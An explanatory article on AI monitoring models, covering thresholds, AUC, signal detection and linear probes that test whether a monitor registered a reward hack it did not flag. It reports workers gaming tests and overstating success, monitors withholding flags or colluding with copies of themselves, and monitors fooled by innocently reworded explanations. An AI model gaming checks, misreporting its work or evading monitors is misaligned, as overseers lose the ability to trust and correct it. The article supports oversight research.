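# Looking inside a monitoring model to see whether it detected a problem it did not flag

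## What a monitoring model is and how its activations are read

A monitoring model, or monitor, is an AI model that reads the work of another AI model, the worker, and gives a verdict on whether something is wrong with it. Developers use monitors because AI agents now produce far more text and code than people can check by hand. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes one such system, which the company runs on its own internal traffic. Light classifiers run first, then a model-based reviewer, then an investigative agent, and people respond at the end.

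When a monitor lets a problem through, it may have failed to detect the problem, or it may have detected it and given a verdict that did not reflect it. The output is the same in both cases, so researchers have begun to examine the numbers that a monitor computes while it processes the text. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed the general question earlier, in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, for a model that predicts what cameras will record. Some plans tamper with the cameras so that the picture looks good whatever is really happening. The model may have information about the tampering even though its predicted picture shows nothing wrong, and that information is difficult to extract.

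### What the monitor receives

*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines a monitor as a language model paired with a prompt, so the same model with a different prompt is a different monitor. The prompt describes the behaviour to look for and the scale on which to score it. The transcript follows the prompt and records the worker's task, its stated reasoning, its actions and their results.

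Monitors differ in how much of that record they receive. Storf and colleagues remove the worker's reasoning and leave the user's messages, the commands and the outputs, because stated reasoning can be illegible or inaccurate about what led to an action. The monitor in *Spilling the Beans* (2025) receives everything except the worker's system prompt and private scratchpad. OpenAI's reviewer gets the recent conversation, the reasoning and the tool use, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*. In *A False Average*, Shiromani and Richter (2026) ran their monitors once on the full transcript and once with the reasoning blanked out. These choices limit what anyone can later claim about a miss, since a monitor cannot have registered evidence that was not in its input.

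Much of the work on monitors concerns reward hacks, in which a worker passes a task's automatic check without doing the intended work. *Eliciting Hidden Knowledge from Monitors with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bowkis and Africa, 2026) gives the example of a check that only looks for a file containing two particular strings. The worker writes that file directly, without making the configuration change the strings were supposed to confirm.

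In this invented example, a billing program has a rounding bug, and a worker is assigned to fix it. An existing test expects a total of 20.15, but the program returns 20.14. The worker leaves the program alone, changes the expected total in the test to 20.14, runs the tests, and reports that the rounding issue is resolved and all tests pass. The monitor receives the whole transcript, including the edit to the test file, and gives it a suspicion score of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The threshold for raising a flag is 0.5, so nobody is alerted.

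Real coding agents do similar things. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe overselling of success in around 2% of them. In one, the agent had to convert a set of integration tests. It removed a failing test and then announced that the tests were converted.

### From a suspicion score to a flag

A monitor usually writes some reasoning and then a number. Storf and colleagues use a scale of 1 to 10, *Spilling the Beans* uses 0 to 100, and Shiromani and Richter use 0 to 1. The meaning of the number depends on the prompt. The prompt in *Spilling the Beans* suggests treating the score as the probability that the worker behaved inappropriately, with 50 meaning no idea either way. Shiromani and Richter use a rubric that sorts scores into bands. A score between 0.2 and 0.4 means that the transcript contains something unusual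 or ambiguous but no concrete evidence of cheating, and is still probably honest. Under that rubric, the 0.2 in the rounding-bug case is a weak signal, but not a fully clean score.

Storf and colleagues record a 5 when they cannot extract a valid score, for instance because the model refused to answer, so a 5 does not always reflect a judgement.

The monitor outputs a verdict, which is either a yes-or-no answer or a score that someone compares with a threshold. A transcript gets a flag if its score reaches the threshold. A miss is a transcript that contains a problem but gets no flag, and a false alarm is a flag on a clean transcript. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms.

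Researchers commonly choose the threshold by deciding how many false alarms they will accept. Shiromani and Richter scored 984 legitimate solutions and, without using any reward hacks, set the threshold at the 95th percentile of those scores so that the monitor would flag about 5% of honest solutions. For their main monitor, the threshold was 0.30, but it flagged 8.4% of the same solutions because it gives only a limited set of distinct scores and many honest solutions scored exactly 0.30.

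Even a 5% false-alarm rate is high when real problems are rare. Suppose that 10 transcripts in 10,000 contain a problem and that the monitor catches all ten. It will also flag about 500 clean ones, so roughly one flag in fifty is real. Storf and colleagues concentrate on performance at low false-alarm rates because they expect the behaviour they look for to be rare and people have to read the flags. In a layered system, the first layer can allow more false alarms. Diario TI reports that OpenAI tunes its first layer to catch as many cases as possible, even though this produces false alarms, and that the next layer also receives a random 5% of the traffic that the first did not flag.

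Whether a given transcript counts as a miss therefore depends partly on the threshold people chose. In a separate part of their study, Shiromani and Richter calibrated a monitor on the honest work of three particular agents. That work scored so close to zero that the thresholds fell to between 0.05 and 0.10. A score of 0.2 would raise a flag at those thresholds but not at 0.5, even though the monitor processed the transcript in the same way.

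### Activations, layers and positions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, typically several dozen. Each layer recalculates every token's list, drawing on the lists of the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to predict the next token. The lists produced by the layers are called the model's activations. There is one list for each layer at each token position, and in the models discussed here each list holds thousands of numbers.

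Reading activations requires choosing a layer and a position. In the rounding-bug case, the activations at the first line of the task description cannot contain anything about the edited test, because the edit comes later in the transcript. Shiromani and Richter read the activations at the last token of the prompt, which comes after the whole transcript and just before the model would begin its verdict. They tried eight layers in each of two models because nobody knows in advance which layer will be the easiest place to read a given kind of information.

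### The linear probe

The numbers in an activation carry no labels. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a label from them. Its formula is

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation, a list of numbers, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The product w·h means multiplying each number in h by the matching weight and adding up the results. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For example, if h = (2, −1), w = (0.5, −1) and b = −1, then w·h + b = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and p = sigmoid(1), or about 0.73.

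To train a probe on a monitor, researchers run the monitor over many transcripts, knowing which ones contain a reward hack, and save the activation from each. They then adjust w and b until p is high for the transcripts with a reward hack and low for the clean ones. This training does not change the monitor or use its verdicts. Because p is the estimate of a separate classifier built afterwards, a value of 0.73 does not mean that the monitor was 73% sure the transcript contained a reward hack.

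With thousands of weights and a few hundred examples, a probe can fit its training data perfectly and still fail on new data, so only results on transcripts outside the training set show whether it works. Shiromani and Richter divided their transcripts into five groups, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been the test group. They kept all transcripts of the same task in the same group. Otherwise the probe might have learned to recognise particular tasks on which workers often cheat, and scored well without detecting cheating itself.

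*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) uses a more elaborate probe, with an attention mechanism and a small neural network. The probe still outputs a score from 0 to 1, which the study converts to a yes or no using a threshold set for 5% false alarms. The study does the same with the scores from its language-model judge, which range from 0 to 10.

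### Comparing detectors with AUC

Probes and monitors score cases on different scales, so a 0.4 from one is not equivalent to a 0.4 from the other, and either detector may have a badly chosen threshold. Researchers therefore often compare detectors by AUC (area under the curve), which depends only on how a detector ranks the cases. AUC is the chance that the detector scores a random problem case above a random clean one, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

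Take five transcripts with invented scores from a monitor:

| Transcript | True status | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded answer | reward hack | 0.9 |
| Rounding bug, edited test | reward hack | 0.2 |
| Honest fix A | clean | 0.3 |
| Honest fix B | clean | 0.1 |
| Honest fix C | clean | 0.05 |

Two hacks and three clean transcripts make six pairs. The hard-coded answer outscores all three clean transcripts. The edited test outscores B and C but not A. The monitor ranks five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

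At a threshold of 0.5, the same monitor misses one of the two hacks. At 0.15, it catches both but raises one false alarm, on honest fix A. The AUC is 0.83 in both cases because it does not depend on the threshold. AUC is therefore a fair way to compare a probe with a verdict, since a badly placed threshold cannot affect it. However, a high AUC does not guarantee good performance at the threshold people use.

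### Why probe the monitor

Most probes for misbehaviour read the activations of the model that might be misbehaving. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), for example, reports a clear internal signal in models that are reward hacking, and probes that detect it. In the rounding-bug case, such a probe could help show whether the worker's activations marked the edit as a cheat. Understanding how the monitor interpreted the transcript, and why it gave a score of 0.2, requires examining the monitor itself.

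There are also practical reasons to read the monitor's activations instead of the worker's. The worker is often a closed model belonging to another company, while the monitor can be any model able to process the transcript. Bowkis and Africa ran transcripts from outside frontier models through smaller open-weight monitors, whose internal numbers anyone can download and inspect. They read what they call the monitor's comprehension of the transcript, not the worker's own thinking. They add that translating a worker's activations into words would be expensive for models strong enough to do realistic coding, and that a worker might be able to control its activations selectively. A weak but trusted monitor might also become more useful if its activations contained information missing from its verdicts.

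Many monitors are also closed, so outsiders can send them text and receive text back but cannot read their activations. Shiromani and Richter used two closed models, gpt-5.4-nano and claude-sonnet-4.6, as their principal monitors. They therefore probed surrogate monitors, open-weight models that stand in for the closed ones, in this case Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. To check the substitution, they compared verdicts on a deliberately hard set of transcripts, in which another model had rewritten the worker's reasoning to sound innocent. The surrogates' verdicts reached AUCs of 0.57 and 0.69, and the closed Claude monitor's averaged 0.62, so the surrogates were about as weak as the monitor they replaced. But models with similar verdicts can have different activations, and a result about the inside of Qwen3-8B is evidence about the closed monitor only if the two models process such transcripts in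 much the same way. A company that runs its own monitor can avoid this problem by recording the activations directly.

Two questions remain in the rounding-bug case. Did the monitor detect that the edited test was a problem when it scored the transcript 0.2? If it did, does that shift any of the blame for the bad fix onto the monitor?

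## Failing to see a problem and failing to report it

A monitor flags a problem in a transcript only if several steps succeed in order. The evidence must be in the monitor's input and be represented in its activations. The monitor must then recognise the evidence as a sign of a problem. Finally, the concern must be strong enough to pass the threshold for flagging, and the monitor must state it in its verdict.

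A perception failure is a miss in which the monitor never detected the problem, because the evidence was absent, did not reach the activations, or was not recognized as a sign of anything wrong. In a reporting failure, the monitor detected the problem but did not flag it in its verdict.

### The stages of a miss

In the rounding-bug case, the worker changed a test's expected total from 20.15 to 20.14 and left the program unchanged. The monitor scored the transcript 0.2, below the threshold of 0.5. That miss could have happened at any stage.

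| Stage | What has to happen | How the miss could occur | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The monitor receives the edit to the test file | Software shortens the transcript and drops the edit | Perception |
| Encoding | The activations carry the change from 20.15 to 20.14 | The edit sits in a long log and leaves almost no trace in later activations | Perception |
| Recognition | The monitor registers the edit as a way of hiding the bug | The monitor treats the edit as a correction to an outdated test | Perception |
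| Threshold | The concern is strong enough for a flag | The monitor registers the edit as suspicious, but only enough for a 0.2 | Reporting |
| Statement | The verdict expresses the concern | The monitor registers a serious problem and still gives a low score | Reporting |

If the software drops the edit before it reaches the monitor, the miss counts as a perception failure because the monitor detected nothing, but a better monitor would have missed it too.

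Encoding an edit is easy to confuse with recognising it as a problem. Programmers often change expected values for good reasons, such as a new tax rate. To recognise the problem here, the monitor has to connect the edit with the facts that the task was to fix the program and that the program did not change. Its activations could encode the changed number without encoding that the change is a problem.

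A monitor can miss a problem even when its input contains all the evidence. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade security analyses written by other models. The jury received the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. For analyses by one model, DeepSeek-14B, the jury's overall grade was right 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. One analysis claimed that null characters inside a string would make a program reserve too little memory. The claim is false, because the function that measures the string and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character. The jury unanimously accepted the analysis, but an independent expert with the same material rejected it. The jury was grading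 technical correctness, not misconduct, but a monitor that reviews code has to make the same kind of judgement.

The order of the last two stages depends on the monitor's output format. A monitor that answers yes or no applies its own threshold before answering, whereas one that gives a score reports its level of concern, and software then compares the score with the threshold. In the rounding-bug case, the monitor may therefore have accurately reported a weak concern with its score of 0.2, which the software then discarded.

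Recognition is also a matter of degree, so the boundary between the two failures depends on how much concern counts as registering a problem. Research on radiologists' errors has met the same difficulty. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes how Kundel and Nodine recorded radiologists' eye movements as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules. They classed a missed nodule as a search error if the radiologist never looked at it, a recognition error if the radiologist looked at it for less than 600 milliseconds, and a decision error if the radiologist looked for longer. About 30% of errors were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* points out that a single time limit may misclassify some errors, because some abnormalities take longer to recognise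 than others. Anyone who sorts a monitor's misses by measuring its activations will also have to choose a cut-off, and the right one may differ from one type of problem to another.

### Four causes of reporting failure

A strict threshold is the simplest reason a monitor doesn't flag a problem it detected. The monitor detects that the edited test is suspicious and scores it accordingly, but the score falls below the threshold, which people have set high to limit false alarms.

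Poor elicitation means asking the wrong question or asking it in an unsuitable format. If the prompt asks only whether the worker tried to steal data or gain unauthorised access, the monitor can register that the worker edited the test to hide a bug and still correctly answer no. Scoring instructions can have a similar effect. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compares how model judges and human experts grade students' mathematics. In two of its worked cases, the judge names the student's key error but still gives too high a mark. The study attributes this less to a failure to detect errors than to a scoring policy that is lenient when the student's approach is plausible or the final answer is right. Response formats also vary between studies, and *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used two. One asks only for a yes or no, and the other also requires a monitor that finds misbehaviour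 to quote the evidence.

Framing can bias a verdict even when the work under review stays the same. *Context Over Content* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,520 responses that changed only one sentence in the judge's prompt, about the consequences of the verdict. The judges became more lenient, and their written reasoning did not mention the sentence. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports that claiming a fault is present moves a judge's verdict far more than asking the judge to check for it. The effect is largest when the claim appears to come from a domain expert. On four of five datasets, claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than claims of success did. The exception was SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of real software issues, where claims of success overturned more. In the rounding-bug case, the worker's closing statement that the issue is resolved is a claim of success about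 code. A claim inside the transcript had roughly half the effect of one in the system prompt or in a final user message.

In deliberate withholding, the monitor detects the problem and the prompt asks about it, but the monitor gives a low score because of the consequences of flagging it. A monitor trained to protect other copies of itself might do this if it recognised the worker as a copy.

Among reporting failures, only deliberate withholding resembles concealment. A strict threshold or a badly written prompt is a choice people made, and a single sentence can bias a verdict without anyone intending it to. These differences affect who or what is to blame for a miss. Framing can also cause a perception failure instead of a reporting failure. If the worker's claim of success leads the monitor to treat the edit as legitimate, the monitor never registers a problem.

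### Sensitivity and threshold

Two monitors can have the same miss rate for different reasons. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, separates the ability to tell problem cases from clean ones and the amount of evidence required before saying yes. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies it to language models with these formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

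c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

H is the share of problem transcripts that the monitor flags, and FA is the share of clean transcripts it flags. The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) = 0, z(5%) = −1.645 and z(0.1%) = −3.09. The formulas assume that the strength of the monitor's evidence follows a bell curve for clean transcripts and another with the same standard deviation for problem transcripts. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the flagging threshold relative to the midpoint between those centres. With a higher c, the monitor needs stronger evidence to flag a transcript.

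For example, monitor A might have a sensitivity of 3 and a threshold that allows 0.1% false alarms. Rearranging the first formula gives z(H) = 3 − 3.09 = −0.09, so it catches about 46% of problems. If monitor B has a sensitivity of 1.5 and allows 5% false alarms, then z(H) = 1.5 − 1.645 = −0.145, and it catches about 44%.

| Monitor | d′ | False alarms | Problems caught | Problems missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
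| A | 3 | 0.1% | 46% | 54% |
| B | 1.5 | 5% | 44% | 56% |
| A with a looser threshold | 3 | 5% | 91% | 9% |
| B with a stricter threshold | 1.5 | 0.1% | 6% | 94% |

A and B have similar miss rates, but most of A's misses can be fixed by loosening its threshold. If A is allowed to flag 5% of clean transcripts, its catch rate rises to about 91%, its criterion falls from 1.59 to 0.15, and about five in six of its original misses disappear. The transcripts it newly catches had already scored higher than 95% of clean ones, so A's output contained a usable warning that the original threshold excluded. B would have to flag about 44% of clean transcripts to reach the same catch rate.

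A's strict threshold may still have been a sensible choice, because the looser one produces fifty times as many false alarms.

The two monitors also differ in AUC, which is about 0.98 for A and 0.86 for B if their scores follow the assumed bell curves. Real scores may not. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version of the theory in which the two curves have different widths, and notes that AUC requires no assumption about their shape. The shape matters most at very low false-alarm rates. At a rate of 0.1%, a test with 1,000 clean transcripts should produce only one false alarm, which is too few to place the threshold reliably.

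The distinction matters when people compare published miss rates. Yang and colleagues tested 22 models on 3,010 examples, half misbehaviour and half benign. Open-source monitors had consistently higher miss rates than proprietary ones, and across most monitors a lower miss rate came with a higher false-alarm rate. A monitor's miss rate alone therefore does not show whether it has trouble distinguishing misbehaviour from benign behaviour or needs more evidence before it raises a flag.

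Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured the two quantities separately. Five models reviewed restaurant recommendations that were either correct or broke exactly one of the user's requirements. The input always included a customer review that revealed any violation. The researchers varied only how much detail the input gave about the checks the recommending model claimed to have made, and whether labels linked each customer review to a restaurant. Without the labels, the reviewing models rejected at least 99% of the faulty recommendations at every level of detail, but their rejections of correct ones rose from 39% with no account of the checks to 60% with the most detailed account. Accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70. The models had become more inclined to reject (the criterion went from −0.94 to −1.58), but no worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones (d′ went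 from 2.42 to 2.68).

As Chen and colleagues observe, the remedy for low sensitivity is a more capable model, and for a badly placed criterion it is recalibration. Their experiment provides little evidence about misses because the models missed almost nothing. Catch rates so close to 100% also make d′ imprecise, since z(100%) is infinite and the estimate depends on a statistical correction.

Sensitivity measured from a monitor's verdicts reflects everything that happens between the transcript and the score, not just perception. A monitor that recognises every reward hack could still have a low d′ if a confusing scoring scale made its scores erratic. The same problem arises in animal experiments. *Rewarding animals based on their subjective percepts* explains that a shift in an animal's responses can come from how it perceives a stimulus or from how it decides, and that a simple choice task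 cannot separate the two.

### Information gap and elicitation error

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, divide a monitor's error in another way. Their monitor reads the task and the worker's stated reasoning, or chain of thought, but not the output that follows. It must judge whether that output will have some property, such as being a reward hack. They model the monitor as first predicting the output from the reasoning, then deciding whether such an output has the property.

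Each step has its own error:

information gap = average KL(π(O | X, Z) ‖ q(O | X, Z))

elicitation error = average KL(g(Y | X, O) ‖ v(Y | X, O))

X is the task, Z the stated reasoning, O the output and Y the property. The worker's actual probabilities for each output are π, and the monitor's prediction of them is q. The correct labelling of outputs is g, and the monitor's is v. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are the same.

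If the two errors sum to E, the monitor's accuracy is at most √(2E) below an ideal monitor's. With E = 0.02, the shortfall is at most 20 percentage points. Once E reaches 0.5, the formula allows a shortfall of 100 points, so the limit is no longer useful.

In the rounding-bug case, suppose the worker writes only "I will get the tests passing" in its reasoning, and the monitor predicts that it will repair the program. The worker edits the test instead, so the wrong prediction adds to the information gap. Now suppose the monitor sees the edit and gives a probability of 0.2 that it is a reward hack, when the correct probability is 1. That adds ln(1/0.2), or about 1.6, to the elicitation error.

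An information gap leads to perception failures, because the monitor has not worked out what the worker is doing. Elicitation error can involve either a perception failure or a reporting failure. Anwar and colleagues define it to include cases where the monitor knows the output but struggles to identify the property, either because the model is too limited or because the description of the property is ambiguous. A model too limited to recognise a reward hack has a perception failure, while a model that recognises the hack but is given a question that does not cover it has a reporting failure. The 0.2 adds the same 1.6 in both cases. The remedies that Anwar and colleagues propose also address both failures, since they include more capable monitors and better ways of drawing out the monitor's judgement.

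They expect elicitation error to be the larger of the two in current models, which have little ability to hide information in their reasoning. Their examples are monitors distracted by misleading explanations and monitors taken over by instructions planted in the text. This does not mean that monitors usually detect problems and fail to report them. In the rounding-bug case, the monitor receives the edit itself and has almost nothing to predict, so almost all of its error is elicitation error. Dividing the error this way therefore cannot show whether the monitor registered the problem.

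### What behaviour alone can show

A strict threshold is the easiest cause to check, because the original score is on record and anyone can compare it with a lower threshold without rerunning the monitor. Testing the prompt or the framing requires changing the input and rerunning the monitor. If the monitor flags the edited test under a better prompt, it can recognise the problem, but it may not have done so on the first run.

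Psychologists have used follow-up questions to find out whether people take in more than they report. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge the lengths of two lines while an unexpected red line appeared briefly. Afterwards, 28.6% said they had noticed nothing unusual. When told about the line and asked which side it had been on, 63.6% of this group answered correctly, against the 50% expected from guessing. In a second experiment, some participants saw no extra line, so the researchers could measure false alarms. Participants as a group had a criterion of 0.31, meaning they tended to say no when unsure. Because each person went through only one such trial, the results do not show which individuals had taken in the line.

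A monitor's answer to a follow-up question is weaker evidence that it noticed the problem earlier. The participants could no longer see the red line, so their answers had to draw on something they had already taken in. A monitor still has the whole transcript in its input. If someone asks whether the worker changed a test's expected value, the question directs the monitor to the edit, and it can process that part of the transcript again. It could therefore answer correctly even if it had missed the edit the first time.

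If the monitor wrote in its reasoning during the original run that the worker changed the test to hide the bug, but still gave a clean verdict, that is direct evidence of a reporting failure. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes a check for such contradictions. A separate model, GPT-4o, compares each verdict with its explanation and labels the pair consistent, contradictory or unclear, without judging the code. In *Model Organisms of Collusion* (2026), Rivera, Spiesberger and colleagues found that two baseline monitors approved 79% and 71% of sabotaged items. Judging by their written reasoning, the monitors recognised the sabotage and approved it anyway in only 14% and 12% of cases.

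When a monitor's written reasoning does not mention a problem, the monitor may have missed it or may have detected it without reporting it. The judges in *Context Over Content* changed their verdicts in response to a sentence they never mentioned, so written reasoning can omit something that affected the outcome. Researchers train probes on monitors' activations partly to investigate whether a monitor detected a problem it did not mention.

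### When the monitor reviews its own work

Using the worker's own model as the monitor can reduce the information gap. In the framework of Anwar and colleagues, the gap then falls to zero, because the monitor predicts the worker's outputs with the worker's own probabilities. But *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that some ways of arranging self-review make the verdicts worse.

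The researchers tested ten models and compared three ways of presenting an action for rating. In the baseline, the action appeared in a new conversation as part of the user's message. In the previous-turn format, it appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model produced the action and rated it within a single reply. They also varied the action's actual author to separate the effect of format from that of authorship.

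In one test, the model wrote patches for real software issues and rated their correctness, and each project's own tests determined whether the patches worked. Baseline ratings separated working patches from broken ones with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches by GPT-5 in these two self-review formats, the AUC stayed at 0.99. A developer who tested a monitor only on other models' work could therefore overestimate how well it would review its own.

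In another test, comments planted in the code led models to write insecure patches. In one setting, the models were five times more likely to approve such a patch when the format presented it as their own. The effect also appeared in risk ratings. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in the baseline but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Equally large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. More reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias.

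Telling a model in the baseline prompt that it, or another model, had written the patch typically changed its average ratings by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. Ratings shifted much more when the patch appeared in the conversation as something the model had just produced, and most when the model really had produced it. Khullar and colleagues infer that models recognise their own output in some way.

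The baseline results show that the models can usually recognise these problems. When a model rates a leak 9 in a new conversation and 0 as its own action, its leniency cannot come from missing evidence or a general inability to judge leaks. But the two ratings come from separate runs with different activations. The model may have recognised the leak as serious in both runs and reported it in only one, or presenting the leak as its own action may have stopped it from recognising that the leak was serious.

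Khullar and colleagues found that self-review raised ratings more for broken patches than for working ones. A uniform increase could not explain the fall in AUC, because it would have left the ranking of the patches unchanged. The larger increase for broken patches could mean that a model has more difficulty recognising faults in its own work, or that it recognises them but gives them less weight in the rating.

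The researchers note that the outcome resembles collusion, in which a monitor deliberately covers for a copy of itself, but they think these models were probably not scheming. They leave the internal cause to future work. Finding it would require examining the activations from the run in which the model gave the lenient rating.

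## What a linear probe on the monitor can and cannot show

If a linear probe separates problem transcripts from clean ones much better than the monitor's verdicts do, the monitor's activations held information about the problem that its verdicts lacked. It is harder to establish whether the monitor detected the problem, because the probe may have learned to detect it from the labels.

### Labelled transcripts

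A probe learns whatever distinguishes the two groups of transcripts in its training data, so its results depend on where those groups came from. The dataset for the main probe experiment on monitors comes from *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), which ran more than 40,000 trials on 1,860 command-line tasks from five public benchmarks. The worker was told to look for ways to pass the automatic check without solving the task as intended. A language-model judge sorted the results, 395 tasks went through a second round of trials, and 331 remained after automated classification and spot checks by people. The dataset contains 3,632 transcripts of reward hacks by three frontier models and 2,352 transcripts of honest solutions. In the most common type of hack, the worker's solution passes every test but contains no real logic.

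The honest solutions come from runs without the instruction to cheat, so anything in a transcript that reveals the instruction also predicts the label. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) reports that a classifier using only the words in the first two steps reached an AUC of about 0.97 on transcripts where the instruction was still visible. Terminal Wrench includes a version in which another model removed explicit mentions of hacking from the worker's messages, but a deliberately over-inclusive filter for remarks about the assignment, described in the same paper, still flagged 34% of those transcripts. A probe trained on such data might detect that the worker was told to cheat rather than whether it did.

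### Saving the activations and testing the probe

Researchers save the monitor's activation at the last token before the verdict begins. At a later token, after the monitor had started to write that the work looked suspicious, the activation could contain the verdict itself, and the probe would only recover what was already in the monitor's output.

Picking the layer with the highest AUC can make a probe look better than it is. Suppose eight layers are equally informative and their measured AUCs differ only by chance. The highest of the eight will then overstate how well the probe would do on new transcripts. To avoid this, researchers can choose the layer on one set of transcripts and measure the AUC on another.

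Splitting the data by task is particularly important with Terminal Wrench. It has about 18 transcripts per task on average, so a random split would put most tasks in both the training and the test data.

Finally, researchers calculate the AUC of the monitor's verdicts on the transcripts they used to test the probe. The difference is the probe–verdict gap:

probe–verdict gap = AUC(probe) − AUC(verdict)

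Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025) introduced a similar measure, the black-to-white boost, in their work on deception probes. Shiromani and Richter describe the boost as how much a white-box probe, which uses a model's activations, outperforms the model's stated answer.

A strict flagging threshold cannot cause a gap in AUC between the probe and the monitor, but the probe still has two advantages. It is trained on labelled examples of the same kinds of hacks it is tested on, while the monitor usually has only a written description of what to look for. The probe also gives finely graded scores, whereas monitors tend to use a few round numbers. A monitor that scored every transcript 0.1 would have an AUC of 0.5 even if its activations perfectly separated the hacks from the honest solutions.

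### Probing a monitor on reworded hacks

Monitors get much of their evidence from workers' explanations. In the tests by Bercovich and colleagues, a judge model had an AUC of 0.97 on full transcripts and 0.92 when it received only commands and outputs. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the share of hacks it caught fell from 82% to 44%.

Shiromani and Richter focused on hacks where the worker's explanation mattered most. They started with 1,095 hacks by one worker model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and selected 251 that one monitor caught from the full transcript and another missed from the actions alone. The probe experiment used 100 of these hacks and 150 honest solutions. The worker's explanations in the hacks were reworded to look innocent, while the commands and outputs stayed the same.

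Shiromani and Richter trained logistic regression probes on activations from the two surrogate monitors, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. They rescaled the activations so that each dimension had the same spread, and used the default penalty on large weights. They tested every probe on tasks outside its training data.

| Detector | Material it received | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B verdict | Reworded transcript | 0.57 |
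| Qwen3-32B verdict | Reworded transcript | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 verdict | Reworded transcript | 0.62 |
| Probe on Qwen3-8B | Reworded transcript | 0.94 |
| Probe on Qwen3-32B | Reworded transcript | 0.98 |
| Either probe, trained only on unaltered hacks | Reworded transcript | 0.86 |
| Length alone | Reworded transcript | 0.66 |
| Probe on Qwen3-8B | Actions only | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 verdict | Actions only | 0.73 |
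| Length alone | Actions only | 0.67 |

The AUC gap between the probe and the verdict was 0.37 for the smaller surrogate and 0.29 for the larger one. Gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance. With 100 hacks and 150 honest solutions, a standard approximation gives margins of error of about 0.03 for an AUC of 0.94 and 0.07 for an AUC of 0.57, although transcripts from the same task are not fully independent. If the scores followed the bell curves of signal detection theory, then at a 5% false-alarm rate the 8B probe would catch about 71% of the hacks and the 8B verdict about 8%.

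Shiromani and Richter chose the 8B layer after seeing the results, so 0.94 is probably a little too high. The AUCs for the eight layers, from the earliest to the latest, were 0.94, 0.91, 0.91, 0.88, 0.86, 0.87, 0.88 and 0.86. Even the lowest, 0.86, was far above the verdict's 0.57. For the 32B surrogate, they picked the layer in a preliminary run on shortened transcripts, and all eight layers had AUCs between 0.92 and 0.98 on the full transcripts.

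In both surrogates, the probe's AUC was highest in the earlier layers and somewhat lower in the last ones. The monitor may have detected the hacks early, with the signal fading before the verdict. The same pattern would also appear if the early layers encoded features of the text that happen to distinguish the two groups, and later layers dropped them.

Transcript length explains little of the result. When Shiromani and Richter compared only hacks and honest solutions of similar length, the 8B probe had an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.64 for length alone.

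Writing style is a more serious concern. The honest solutions kept the worker's own explanations, while another model had written the explanations in the hacks, so a probe could have learned to tell the two writers apart. To test this, Shiromani and Richter trained probes on unaltered hacks and honest solutions, then tested them on reworded hacks from other tasks. The training data did not include the reworded style, yet both probes reached an AUC of 0.86. Style therefore cannot explain the whole gap. It may explain some of the difference between 0.86 and the higher figures, but probes also tend to do worse on material that differs from their training data, which would lower the AUC in the same way.

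Shiromani and Richter then removed the explanations and trained 8B probes on only the actions from 150 hacks and 150 honest solutions. The best layer reached only 0.78, close to the Claude monitor's 0.73. They had decided before the test that a result of at least 0.90 would mean the probe's advantage came from the actions, and a result of at most 0.75 would mean it came from the explanations. The result fell between these thresholds, much closer to the second. Most of the probe's advantage therefore depends on the reworded explanations, which also made the verdicts so inaccurate.

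### The behavioural control

The gap may arise because the monitor detects the hack but the innocent explanation stops it from raising a flag. If innocent explanations generally had this effect, they should also keep the monitor from flagging a worker whose actions are plainly wrong. Shiromani and Richter tested this with the Claude monitor, counting a hack as caught if the monitor gave it a score of at least 0.5.

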